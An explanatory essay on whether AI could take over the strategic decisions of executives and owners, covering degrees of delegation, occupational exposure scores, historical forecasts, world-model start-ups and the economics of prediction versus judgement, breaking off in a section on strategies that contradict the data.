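# Whether AI can replace the strategic judgement of executives and owners, and what that means for the economics of automating management

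## What executives and owners decide, and what replacing them would mean

A few people decide what a firm will sell, where its money goes and who runs its parts, often years before anyone can tell whether they chose well. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, now do a good deal of office work, and agents built on them can carry out long tasks with ordinary software. Executives, economists and AI companies therefore argue about whether AI could also make these decisions, and whether a firm would gain by letting it. Some think AI can replace executives outright. Others expect judgement about the distant future to remain hard to automate for a long time. A third group expects AI to reduce the number of middle managers while people keep the top jobs.

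Some of this disagreement is about words. "The people at the top" covers several jobs, and "replace" covers several arrangements.

### Who decides what, and who loses

The owners of a firm keep what remains after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. They can be founders, families or dispersed shareholders. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,114 manufacturing firms in six countries. Families owned 57% of these firms and dispersed shareholders owned 23%. Owners choose the board of directors and decide whether to put money in, take it out or sell their stake, which they lose if the firm fails.

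The board acts for the owners. It hires, sets the pay of and dismisses the chief executive, and it approves the largest commitments. Directors risk losing their seats, damaging their reputations and sometimes being sued. Bandiera and colleagues define the chief executive as the highest-ranking person who is in charge of the organisation, has executive powers and reports to the board. The term "executive" covers anyone hired to direct a firm or a large part of it. Executives risk their jobs, their bonuses and perhaps their future job prospects. Middle managers coordinate and supervise other people, deciding who does what by when, but do not set the firm's direction. They can also lose their jobs, though rarely over a choice of strategy.

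When an investment fails, the executive who backed it may lose a salary, but the owner loses the money invested. So replacing an executive means giving the job to AI. Replacing an owner could mean either that something other than a person holds the claim on the profits, or that the owner keeps the claim and stops making decisions. Many shareholders already have the second arrangement, collecting dividends and leaving the decisions to others.

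### A second factory

Suppose a firm with one factory is deciding whether to build another. Construction costs $100 million now, and the returns arrive over the next ten years. The firm discounts future money at 8%, so it treats $1.08 a year from now as worth $1 today. If the finance department expects $16 million a year, the ten payments are worth about $107 million today, and the firm should build. At $14 million a year, they are worth $94 million, and it should not. If $16 million is right but the customers come two years late, the firm receives only the last eight payments, and the total falls to $79 million.

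A spreadsheet does this arithmetic instantly. The $16 million is hard to estimate, because it depends on demand in year seven, whether a rival builds first, and what the firm does with the plant once it is built. The arithmetic also can't determine whether the firm should expand its manufacturing at all, rather than move into another business or return the $100 million to its owners.

Strategic judgement here means deciding what a firm should aim at and commit resources to when the results come late and nobody can calculate them in advance. (Economists who model AI as a fall in the cost of prediction use "judgement" more narrowly, to mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be, or "payoff judgement".) A long horizon is a period in which many decisions build on one another before their results are known. The factory has a long horizon because its site limits its size, its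 size shapes the machinery and the hiring, and all of these limit how the firm can respond if prices fall in year five. By then it may be impossible to tell which earlier choices caused the damage. Feedback on the decision-maker is also slow. Bandiera and colleagues found that a new chief executive takes three years to affect a firm's performance.

### What fills an executive's week

The factory also shows how many kinds of work an executive does. The executive has to gather information on land prices and order books, forecast sales, choose the aim, and allocate capital to this project ahead of competing ones. They also have to negotiate with the builder, the bank and the town, and give experienced staff a reason to leave the old plant for the new one. When the board asks in year four why half the building is empty, the executive has to answer for the result.

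AI helps more with some of these than with others. In *AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership*, a policy paper from the business school HEC Paris, Jourdan (2026) had seven AI systems rate how far AI could support or automate executive tasks, and compared the ratings with 45 interviews. Checking compliance with rules scored highest, followed by performance monitoring and scheduling. Financial and risk analysis scored somewhat above the middle. Strategy was in the bottom band, along with motivation, crises, culture and relations with outside parties. Jourdan concedes that AI systems are imperfect judges of their own abilities, so the ranking is a rough guide at best. But it does show that strategy combines different kinds of work. Even in the bottom band, Jourdan gives AI the work of spotting trends and modelling scenarios, and leaves people to set the direction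 and accept responsibility.

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School had the assistants of 27 chief executives code their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Their companies had average revenue of $13.1 billion. The World Economic Forum's *This is how CEOs of multi-billion dollar companies spend their time* (2018) gives the split by subject: 25% on reviews of business units and functions, 25% on people and relationships, 21% on strategy, 16% on organisation and culture, and 4% each on operating plans and on mergers and acquisitions. The executives spent about 36% of their time reacting to issues as they came up, according to Moore's *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time Management* (2018). The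 sample is small and far from random, since all 27 had attended a workshop for new chief executives that Porter and Nohria led.

Bandiera and colleagues studied a much larger sample of much smaller firms, with a median of 300 employees. They telephoned each chief executive or an assistant every day for a week, and found that the average chief executive spent 70% of the time interacting with other people and only 4% on emergencies. Porter and Nohria's 36% is much higher, but an issue that comes up during the day need not be an emergency, and the firms were very different. Both studies found that most of a chief executive's job happens in conversation.

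These percentages don't measure how much each activity contributes to the job's value. The decision to build the factory might take a chief executive forty hours, less than one working week, and matter more than everything else they do that year. An AI could therefore take over most of a chief executive's hours without making that decision, or make that decision and save them very little time.

### Four degrees of substitution

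"AI replaces the executive" can describe at least four arrangements, which differ in who has the last word.

| Degree | Who commits the firm to the factory | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | An executive, who is free to ignore the advice | Frame the question, weigh the answer, decide |
| AI decides subject to approval | AI picks the site, size and date; a person signs or refuses | Judge a finished proposal |
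| AI decides within limits | AI, provided the cost stays under a ceiling that people have set | Set the limits, watch the results, take over what falls outside |
| AI holds full control | AI, which also decides whether the firm should want to grow | Nothing that binds the AI |

A human chief executive does not have full control in this sense. The board must usually approve an investment as large as a second factory. It leaves smaller decisions to the chief executive, whom it can dismiss if it dislikes the results. An AI that did the job of today's chief executives would therefore need approval for some decisions and make others itself within limits. Full control would also give the AI powers that now belong to boards and owners, but company law in many countries requires directors to be human.

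Good results at one degree of delegation are weak evidence about the next, because each step removes a safeguard that may have produced those results. When AI advises, the executive chooses the question, adds what the system could not know (such as that the plant manager is about to resign) and rejects silly answers, so the track record reflects the work of both. When the executive only approves proposals, they see just a finished case for building, and their veto helps only if they can recognise a bad proposal. Reviewers of ten-year projects get little practice at this because they don't yet know how their earlier approvals turned out.

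When an AI makes decisions within limits, nobody checks each one, so the firm relies on limits that someone must write in advance. A $5 million spending ceiling would prevent the AI from buying a factory, but not from agreeing to a lease, a supply contract and a round of hiring that together commit the firm to one. An AI with full control has no such ceiling, and its choice of aims matters as much as its skill in reaching them.

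An invented example shows how much the safeguards can matter. Suppose the factory takes ten linked decisions, an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and any single mistake makes the project fail. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes, it rises to about 78%. Real firms can repair many of their errors, so the example overstates the danger. But the owners would learn little from a trial with the reviewer in place about how the same AI would do alone.

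Conversely, an AI that ruins a firm when it has full control may still be a useful adviser. The difference between advising and having full control also makes it hard to interpret a 2024 survey, cited by Jourdan, in which 43% of 600 chief executives said they believed AI could replace the CEO's job. Some of them may have had in mind a very good adviser, and others an AI running the firm with no human CEO.

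### What "exposure" to AI counts

Claims about which jobs AI can do often rest on exposure scores. The most widely used come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by a team at OpenAI. It uses O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Raters (people in one version, GPT-4 in another) judged whether access to a language model could cut the time needed for each task by at least half without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, one half if extra software built around the model would be needed, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

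On this measure, chief executives are not especially exposed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 923 occupations. Chief executives score 0.452, close to the 0.463 average for management occupations and far below the 0.941 for computer programmers. Yet Fortune (2026), reporting on work by two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI can theoretically cover most tasks in management. Different ways of counting may explain much of the gap. A score of 0.452 over 31 tasks comes to 14 points, which could be 14 tasks with full credit or 28 with half. If half-credit tasks count as covered, the second case would mean AI covers most of a chief executive's tasks.

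That half credit is a choice, and it greatly affects the results. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the 2023 scores with different weights for tasks that need extra software. The number of American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 is 5.5 million with no credit for such tasks and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the weight depends on how much to count software that nobody has built yet.

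Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues think this is because such jobs depend on judgement, relationships and tacit knowledge, which a list of separate tasks leaves out. This is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't prove it. The OECD compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires, and finds that current systems fall furthest short in jobs that need contextual judgement, complex decisions and responsibility.

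Even if chief executives did score close to 1, it would not follow that AI could do the job. A person could go on doing a task indefinitely after AI halves the time it takes, and Mouchel and colleagues state that their index is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate. An executive who reads reports in half the time might run a larger firm. A plain average also gives the decision whether to build a factory no more weight than any other task. And a task can suit AI but still need a person. In Chinese job advertisements, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) found almost no correlation between a task's exposure to AI and how much it depends on a human contribution, with handling customer complaints scoring high on both.

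Firms also have to want the change. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the loss of jobs as separate stages. They point out that an AI able to do a task may still cost more than a person once the firm allows for errors and their consequences. Anthropic measured use from work-related conversations with its model Claude and found that it covered only a fraction of what AI could in theory do. Low use of one company's product and high exposure are both weak evidence about whether AI can do the work.

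The most basic problem with applying the 2023 rubric to executives is that it assumes a worker who sets the task and decides when the result is good enough. It measures whether that worker would finish sooner with access to AI, which is the first of the four degrees, AI as adviser. Even a perfect score would not settle whether anyone should let the AI authorize the factory.

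## The case that AI can replace executives

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He was answering the editors of a book of essays, who had asked whether machines would manage the corporation (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Three years earlier, he and his colleague Allen Newell had said in a speech that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2020).

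He did not conclude that executives would disappear. He thought firms would not necessarily use machines for everything machines can do, because firms gain most by giving each worker or machine the tasks where its relative advantage is greatest. Suppose computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equal quality. An hour of computing then saves a hundred executive hours if spent on investments, but only ten if spent on grievances. The firm therefore does better to use the computer for investment decisions and have executives handle grievances.

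This reasoning for keeping the executive holds only while computing is scarce. Once a firm can rent as much computing as it wants, it can compare costs task by task, and the executive will keep handling grievances only if an hour of their time costs the firm less than six minutes of computing.

Simon's date was wrong. He had also written that it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within ten years, but in 1970 they were still far from doing so. *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, a paper from 1977, found that senior managers were in no imminent danger of disappearing, although computer systems had altered or replaced many managerial functions. Langlois thinks the rest of Simon's 1960 essay held up remarkably well. Machines had taken over well-structured tasks, and people had moved into work full of ambiguity and surprise. But that left investment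 decisions with executives, the opposite of Simon's own example.

Langlois put this down to cost. It is usually cheaper to simplify a narrow machine's surroundings than to build a flexible machine, which is why railway companies laid track instead of designing engines that could cross rough ground. Large language models weaken this explanation because they can process contracts, emails and board papers as people wrote them, so a firm no longer has to turn everything into tables first. Simon's prediction therefore seems much more plausible now than it did in 2002.

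### The argument in premises

People who think AI can replace executives rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from their various statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. Executive work is mostly processing information and choosing among options.
2. AI can read everything a firm records, and never runs short of attention.
3. Once one system does the job well, every firm can have a copy.
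4. Firms that adopt it will beat firms that don't, so the others will have to follow.

All four claims are at least partly empirical. The argument also needs a fifth, that AI chooses at least as well as the executive it replaces. This doesn't follow from the other four, since a system could read every document in the firm and still choose the wrong site for a factory.

Sam Pasupalak, whose start-up Skyfall AI is trying to build an AI chief executive, describes the job in PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* as making "hundreds of decisions every week" with thousands of data points available. At three hundred a week, a chief executive who works the 62.5 hours that Porter and Nohria measured would make a decision every twelve and a half minutes. Most of these decisions must be small, and few can involve strategic judgement.

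Some old evidence suggests that a program can reproduce a professional's choices. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT broke down the steps an investment trust officer took in picking shares, and wrote a program that followed them. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that in several tests the program predicted the officer's portfolios with great accuracy, down to the names and numbers of shares. This shows that one expert's judgement followed a describable procedure, but not that the procedure was any good. Picking shares from a list is also a better-defined problem than deciding what business to be in.

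An obvious objection to replacing chief executives with AI is that they spend most of their time with other people. Supporters can answer that executives use meetings largely to collect information, and that an AI with the firm's records would need fewer of them. That may be true of budget reviews, but it is less plausible for meetings to persuade experienced staff to leave an old plant. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "information processing", which time diaries can't settle.

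The claim about attention is stronger. *Automate the C-Suite* (The Ideas Letter, February 2026), by Leif Weatherby, director of the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, quotes a Harvard Business Review report on AI in boardrooms. The report praises language models because they can absorb vast amounts of information, don't tire and "harbor no personal ambitions". A human director may read the board papers hurriedly or not at all. But "everything a firm records" leaves out whatever nobody wrote down, such as the plant manager's plan to resign. This gap will matter more in some firms than in others, and it will shrink as firms record more of their meetings and messages.

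The biggest difference between AI and a talented executive is that AI can be copied. A brilliant chief executive can run one large firm, perhaps two, but any number of firms can use the same software at once if each pays to run it. This could bring good management to firms that could never hire it. But a system that every rival also uses gives none of them an advantage, and they may all repeat its mistakes. For example, three competitors using the same system on similar market data may each decide to build a factory when the market has room for only one more.

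### Whether competition would force firms to follow

Competition would spread AI management from a few enthusiastic firms to the rest, even if other owners disliked the idea or distrusted the technology. If AI-run firms spotted opportunities sooner, wasted less capital and spent less on management, they could cut prices or expand. The owners of slower firms would then lose money until they did the same or sold.

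In 1964, Burck drew the opposite conclusion from the same mechanism. Business doesn't operate as a monopoly, he wrote, and nothing would leave a company more exposed to clever competitors than handing responsibility to "the neat, clean, consistent judgments of a machine". Rivals could learn to predict the company's decisions or notice what it had overlooked. His reasons are weaker now because he was writing about computers that followed detailed instructions, but competition still hurts firms that delegate to a bad system, just as it hurts firms that refuse a good one.

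Competition may also work slowly, because strategic decisions take a long time to show results. A firm could do well under an AI for several years because it was lucky, or because its previous executives left it in good shape, and rivals would struggle to tell whether the AI was responsible. In pricing or stock control, where results arrive in days, they would find out much sooner. So competition will probably push AI into routine management well before strategy.

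Executives already face some pressure, though it is to use AI rather than to be replaced by it. Nearly four in five chief executives told the AI software company Dataiku that their position could be at risk if their firm failed to get measurable value from AI by the end of 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What Would CEOs Let AI Decide Tomorrow?*. Dataiku has a commercial interest in that finding.

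### What chief executives think of their own jobs

Several well-known executives accept some version of the argument. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East summarises the views of three. Sundar Pichai of Google has suggested that AI could eventually automate many of a chief executive's responsibilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI may one day do his job better than he can. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the payments company Klarna, has argued that AI can perform every role in the company, including his own.

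These claims differ. Pichai's is about many responsibilities at some later date, so a human chief executive could still keep the few that matter most. Altman's is about how well AI could do the whole job, and only Siemiatkowski's is about what AI can do already. Emmett Shear also wrote on X in November 2023, the day before the upheaval that briefly made him head of OpenAI, that most of the CEO job was "very automatable" (Williams, 2023, *Emmett Shear, OpenAI’s 3rd chief executive in 3 days, believes much of*).

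Altman and Pichai are among the few people who know both the technology and the job. They also sell AI, and saying it could replace even them makes their products sound more capable. But it is odd for a chief executive to tell his own board that he could be replaced, which is slight evidence that they are sincere. Still, none of these remarks is a test of whether AI can do the job, and all four men have an interest in seeming unsentimental about their own positions when they ask others to accept automation.

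In 2023, the online education company edX surveyed more than 1,500 executives and knowledge workers. Nearly half of the chief executives thought AI could replace "most" or all of their role, and 47% of executives thought this would be desirable, according to *Nearly half of CEOs believe that AI not only could—but should* (Royle, 2023). Royle does not say how many of the 1,500 were chief executives. Even with random sampling, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points if there were 100 of them, and about four if there were 500.

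The wording matters more than the sample size, since "most" of the role could mean most of its hours and still leave out the big decisions. Andy Morgan, the head of edX's business arm, reads the answers this way. He thinks chief executives welcome automation because it would give them more time to lead, and says that they "aren't going anywhere". edX also sells training, and the same survey found that 79% of executives feared being unprepared for the future of work unless they learned to use AI. The survey is decent evidence that many chief executives find much of their work routine, but it offers little evidence on whether AI can do the rest.

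### Predicting a firm's next state

Skyfall AI has the most specific technical proposal for taking over the remainder. Its founders previously built Maluuba, a Canadian deep-learning company that Microsoft bought in 2017. They argue that language models are the wrong tool for the top job because they learn to predict the next word, and they want a model that predicts what happens next to the firm, as an executive has to. NextView Ventures' *Beyond the Next Word*, by one of Skyfall's investors, gives the example of a price change "five moves later", after competitors have reacted and customers have adjusted.

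Researchers call a system of this kind a world model. Skyfall uses the term for a simulator of a business, though it often refers to simulators of physical space for robots, and BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) describes Skyfall's work that way. Let *s* be the current state of the firm, including its cash, orders, prices, staff and what it knows of its market. Let *a* be an action, such as starting construction. The model estimates *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of each possible next state *s*′ given the current state and the action. Feeding a predicted state back into the model produces the state after that, and repeating this gives a simulated history of any length. The system can then simulate thousands of possible decisions and pick the one that scores best on average.

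At $16 million a year, the second factory gains the firm about $7 million in today's money if customers arrive on time, and loses it about $21 million if they come two years late. If these are the only two possibilities, the firm should build when the chance of delay is below roughly 26%. With a spreadsheet, someone has to supply the chance of delay, whereas a good world model would estimate it and could also test whether a smaller factory or a later start would do better.

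Executives may already simulate decisions in their heads. Strange Loop Canon's *The future of work is world models* argues that every chief executive constantly asks "what happens if I do x", and lacks only an environment to run the experiment in. If so, a model that holds more detail and tries more options might beat intuition. Fortune reports that Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and the investor Roelof Botha also want companies to have a "world model" of their operations, but to replace middle management.

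Learning the probabilities is the hard part. Telling a 20% chance of delay from a 30% chance would take well over a hundred comparable projects by ordinary statistical standards, and a firm may build one factory in a decade. The firm also never sees what would have happened if it hadn't built the factory. Data from other firms could help, as long as their markets were similar enough. Somebody still has to choose the score. If the owners care about keeping the firm in the family as well as about profit, the simulator cannot determine how much of one they should give up for the other.

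Firms also change their own rules. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) argues, with experiments, that models trained in advance fail when a company's software follows business rules that differ from those in the training data, and that an agent does better to look up the rules when it needs them. That makes sense for approval procedures, which are in a system the agent can read, but the agent can't look up a rival's plan to build first.

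Pasupalak told Forbes that AI's success at the theme-park game RollerCoaster Tycoon had given Skyfall confidence, according to Gizmodo. But *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025), a paper he co-wrote, found that human experts outperformed the best available agents more than tenfold at running a simulated park. This supports Skyfall's view that today's agents lack something, but doesn't show that a world model would supply it. Skyfall plans to test this by buying a small software company and putting its AI in charge. Even so, Pasupalak told BetaKit that world models cannot replicate some human skills, such as managing business relationships.

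### From the staff to their bosses

Another argument for replacing executives with AI is based on fairness. If a firm may replace a programmer because software does the work more cheaply, it should apply the same test to the chief executive, who costs far more. Will Dunn made this argument in the New Statesman in 2021, as Boing Boing's *Automating CEOs is more fiscally responsible than automating labor* (2021) recounts. He was responding to a tweet in which Christine Carrillo, an American technology executive, praised an assistant, later found to be in the Philippines, whose work left her time to write and surf every day. Critics replied that somebody who did 60% of Carrillo's job should earn more than she did.

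Later versions of the argument are often half satire. Nolan's *A Case for AI* offers chief executives the comfort usually offered to displaced workers, that the change is inevitable and its efficiency will benefit everyone. The New Republic's *Let's Replace All Corporate Chiefs With AI* gives its proposal in the title.

Weatherby makes the most developed version of this case, starting from history. The mathematics of optimisation, the economic theory of rational choice and the modern computer developed together in the 1940s, often through the work of the same people. In all three, a decision is a search for the best option under a given goal. Machine learning and the modern idea of a manager's purpose both come from this tradition. Weatherby concludes that firms have built machines to do exactly what executives say they do.

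He contrasts this with factories, where machines took over manual work and opened a gulf between workers and the managers who directed them. He sees no such gulf in office work, where an analyst with a spreadsheet and a chief executive both turn information into decisions, so automation "smoothly slides up the org chart". If it reached the top, shareholders might leave the chief executive's post empty and keep only a figurehead, who would be a politician rather than a manager, like the commissioner of America's National Football League.

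Weatherby says he is not proposing this as policy and doesn't think chief executives will be abolished. He claims that the logic firms use to justify automation already applies to the people who invoke it. The weak point in his argument is that it treats the chief executive's work as continuous with the analyst's. An analyst searches for the best option under a goal that someone else has set, whereas strategic judgement includes setting the goal. Weatherby himself quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht as saying that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

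In August 2026, Sente Labs released OpenExecutive, a free, open-source program that acts as an AI executive. *SenteLabsAI/OpenExecutive* (Downes, 2026) quotes a description of it as "a single coherent executive persona backed by 8 specialist Claude agents". The user talks to one AI executive, which passes each request to the specialists that seem relevant, including a strategy chief, an operations chief and a general counsel. It can draw on company documents, remember earlier decisions and raise follow-up actions later. According to a story that spread with the program, a team of developers built it in response to a chief executive who had replaced them with AI. TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic their employers have* (2026) reports that nobody has named the employer and that the project's own materials do not present it as revenge.

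OpenExecutive is an adviser. It cannot sign documents or accept responsibility, and a person must decide whether to follow its advice. But that person may not check the advice carefully, so the system can end up making the decisions in practice without anyone having chosen to let it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues found that managers reviewed documents less carefully when they believed an AI "employee" had produced them.

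The argument from consistency is sound, but it shows only that executives should face the same test as their staff, not that they would fail it. They might pass because their decisions take longer to check. A firm can check a programmer's code the same day, but it takes years to find out that building a factory was a mistake. The argument does explain why so few firms have run the test. Executives decide whether to automate their staff, but only boards and owners can decide to automate the executives, and they depend on those executives for much of what they know about the firm.

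### When it might happen

People have long forecast when machines will match capable professionals, and most of these forecasts have been wrong. Burck collected several in 1964, and Simon's essay contains another.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can perform every human function in an organisation | Well before 1985 |
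| Arthur Samuel, IBM | 1964 | Business people discuss problems with computers almost as they do with staff | About 1984 |
| Marvin Minsky, MIT | By 1964 | Computers are in many ways smarter than people | About 1994 |

Sceptics at the time gave much longer timelines. Samuel, who had taught a computer to beat him at checkers, said building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT compared the field to pioneers at the edge of a continent that might be "two light-years across". Leading researchers had the same machines, yet their forecasts differed by anything from a decade to practically forever.

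However, some of these predictions came true decades late. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and business people now discuss their problems with computers, about four decades after Samuel's deadline. A sceptic in 1985 could fairly have said that Simon had failed, but would have learned little from that about what computers could do in 2026.

Current statements about when AI could do a chief executive's job differ just as widely. Siemiatkowski thinks it can do the job now. Pasupalak told Forbes, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that Skyfall might look at automating businesses worth tens of millions of dollars "perhaps next year", meaning 2027. Pichai says "eventually" and Altman says "one day", so their forecasts, unlike Simon's, can't be checked against a date.

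## The case that long-range judgement resists automation

Many people who doubt that AI will replace executives accept that it can do much of an executive's daily work. They doubt that it can make the few decisions that commit a firm for years, such as whether to build a second factory. Their four main reasons are that a forecast doesn't determine how much an outcome is worth, that good strategies often contradict the available data, that nobody can foresee every outcome, and that results arrive too slowly for anyone to learn much from them.

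### What a forecast leaves out

Suppose a firm can buy a competitor, gaining $100 million if the merger succeeds and losing $60 million if it fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the average gain in millions of dollars is 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*), which is above zero when *p* is above 37.5%. An AI trained on data from thousands of mergers might put the chance at 45%. The deal is then worth $12 million on average, so the firm should buy.

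But someone has to supply the $100 million gain and the $60 million loss. The owners might put the loss at $90 million instead, because a failed merger could also drive away the firm's best engineers. The firm would then need a 47.4% chance of success to break even. At the AI's forecast of 45%, it would lose $4.5 million on average, so it should reject the merger, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

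*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds an economic theory of AI on this distinction. In standard decision theory, a person picks the action *x* with the highest average value of *u*(*x*, θ), where θ is the state of the world and *u* is the payoff from that action in that state. A prediction improves the person's estimate of θ, and the theory normally takes *u* as given. Agrawal and colleagues instead treat finding *u* as work that takes time and effort, which they call judgement, in the narrow, payoff sense. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The decision is obvious if the bank is sure whether the payment is honest or fraudulent. Otherwise, the bank also has to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief.

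Their model implies that even a perfect forecast can be worthless on its own. Suppose nobody has worked out the merger's payoffs yet, and the market is equally likely to grow or shrink. In a growing market, buying the competitor either gains $100 million or loses $60 million, and the firm puts the chance of a gain at 30%. The same payoffs and odds apply, independently, in a shrinking market. Buying without working out the payoffs would lose $12 million on average in either market, so the firm stays out even if it knows which way the market will go.

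| What the firm has | What it does | Average gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor payoffs | Stays out | 0 |
| A perfect forecast of the market | Stays out | 0 |
| The payoffs in both kinds of market | Buys if the deal pays in at least one | 17.4 |
| Both | Buys if the deal pays in the market that is coming | 30 |

Knowing that the market will grow doesn't help a firm that doesn't know whether growth makes the deal a good one. If the firm knows the payoffs but not the market, there is a 9% chance that the deal pays in both markets, and buying gains $100 million. There is a 42% chance that it pays in only one, and buying then gains $20 million on average. The firm's expected gain is therefore $17.4 million. A forecast of the market adds $12.6 million to that, but it adds nothing if the firm hasn't worked out the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and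 judgement generally complement each other, which suggests that cheap AI forecasts should make people with good judgement more valuable.

However, Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only people can do the judging, as they say in a footnote. Their reason was that AI at the time could not work out values that people carry in their heads, except through simple experiments in closed settings. The model therefore can't show that payoff judgement resists automation, because it starts from that premise.

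The obvious reply is that AI can learn a firm's payoffs from its past choices. Suppose a firm has considered many mergers, each of which would gain it $100 million if it succeeded and lose it $60 million if it failed. The firm accepted every merger with at least a 45% chance of success and rejected every one with a chance of 40% or less. If it cared only about the money, it would have accepted the mergers with a 40% chance too. Its choices imply that it treats a failure as a loss of between $67 million and $82 million, perhaps because failure is also embarrassing. An AI could infer this range from the firm's records and use it to judge the next deal, even if nobody at the firm had ever put a dollar value on embarrassment.

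Agrawal and colleagues expect some of this themselves. People can learn the right response to a common situation and program it. When a situation is so rare that nobody can predict it, the best response may be a cautious default, which a machine can also follow. People are left with the cases in between, where a good forecast exists but nobody has yet worked out what to do about it. Even there, firms can study what people decide and try to encode it. The same three economists add in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that people will hand some decisions to machines even when a human contribution would have improved them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) go further in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, arguing that as AI systems learn to plan and act for themselves, they take over the judgement that earlier economic models reserved for people.

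But past choices can fit more than one set of values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this problem in AI systems. Two accounts of how a system sees the world can fit all its observed behaviour and still imply different choices once its surroundings change. An observer can sometimes rule out a few decisions, but often can't tell which of the others the system will take. The same logic should hold for firms. Perhaps the firm rejected the 40% mergers because it feared losing its engineers, or because its chief executive feared losing his job. Both explanations fit every past merger, but they imply different decisions about the second factory, where the engineers would stay whatever happened and the chief executive could still lose his job. An AI that learned from the records might copy the chief executive's fear, which the owners never wanted.

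AI could also estimate payoffs directly, since most of a firm's payoffs are sums of money and estimating these is a kind of prediction. The cost of losing the engineers, for example, depends on how many would resign and how long it would take to replace them. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates four activities that people often confuse. Prediction is about what will happen, and evaluation scores something against a criterion. Organisational judgement settles which grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation commits the firm. Hill thinks that machine evaluation may become so cheap that a firm could check a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, but the firm would still have to choose the criteria.

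Only a fairly small part of a firm's strategic judgement, then, cannot come from a forecast, such as whether a family would accept lower profits to keep control or how much risk the owners will bear. These questions matter a great deal, but the owners could answer them in an afternoon and tell the AI. The distinction between prediction and judgement is therefore a better argument for keeping owners involved than for keeping a full-time executive.

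### Strategies that contradict the data

In 1888 the American scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never build a flying machine, because no bird heavier than fifty pounds could fly and the largest flying birds had trouble getting off the ground. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the day, also called such machines impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died trying to fly in 1896. After Samuel Langley's public attempts failed in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years, about nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

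*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) uses this history to argue that AI cannot replace human decision-making under uncertainty. A reasonable person in 1900 who weighed the evidence, and gave extra weight to experts, would have concluded that powered flight was a delusion. On Felin and Holweg's view, a language model trained on everything written by then would have repeated LeConte's conclusion. They call a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and think that new knowledge depends on such beliefs. Someone with a theory of why a thing should work can see which experiment would test it, and the experiment then produces new data. The Wrights, for example, built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wings themselves.

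The argument matters for firms because opportunities that look good to everyone rarely last long. If all the data support building a second factory, rivals with similar data are probably planning one too. A firm makes unusual profits when it sees value that others have missed, and most of the evidence may then suggest that the firm is wrong.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, makes the idea more precise with a ladder of four levels of causal reasoning. The factory examples here are invented.

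| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if this continues? | Will orders at the old plant keep growing? |
| 2 | What happens if we do something familiar? | How many more orders would a 5% price cut bring in? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Would licensing the design to other makers, as firms in another industry do, beat building a plant? |
| 4 | What would have to be true for a new kind of business to work? | Could customers make the product themselves from parts we send them? |

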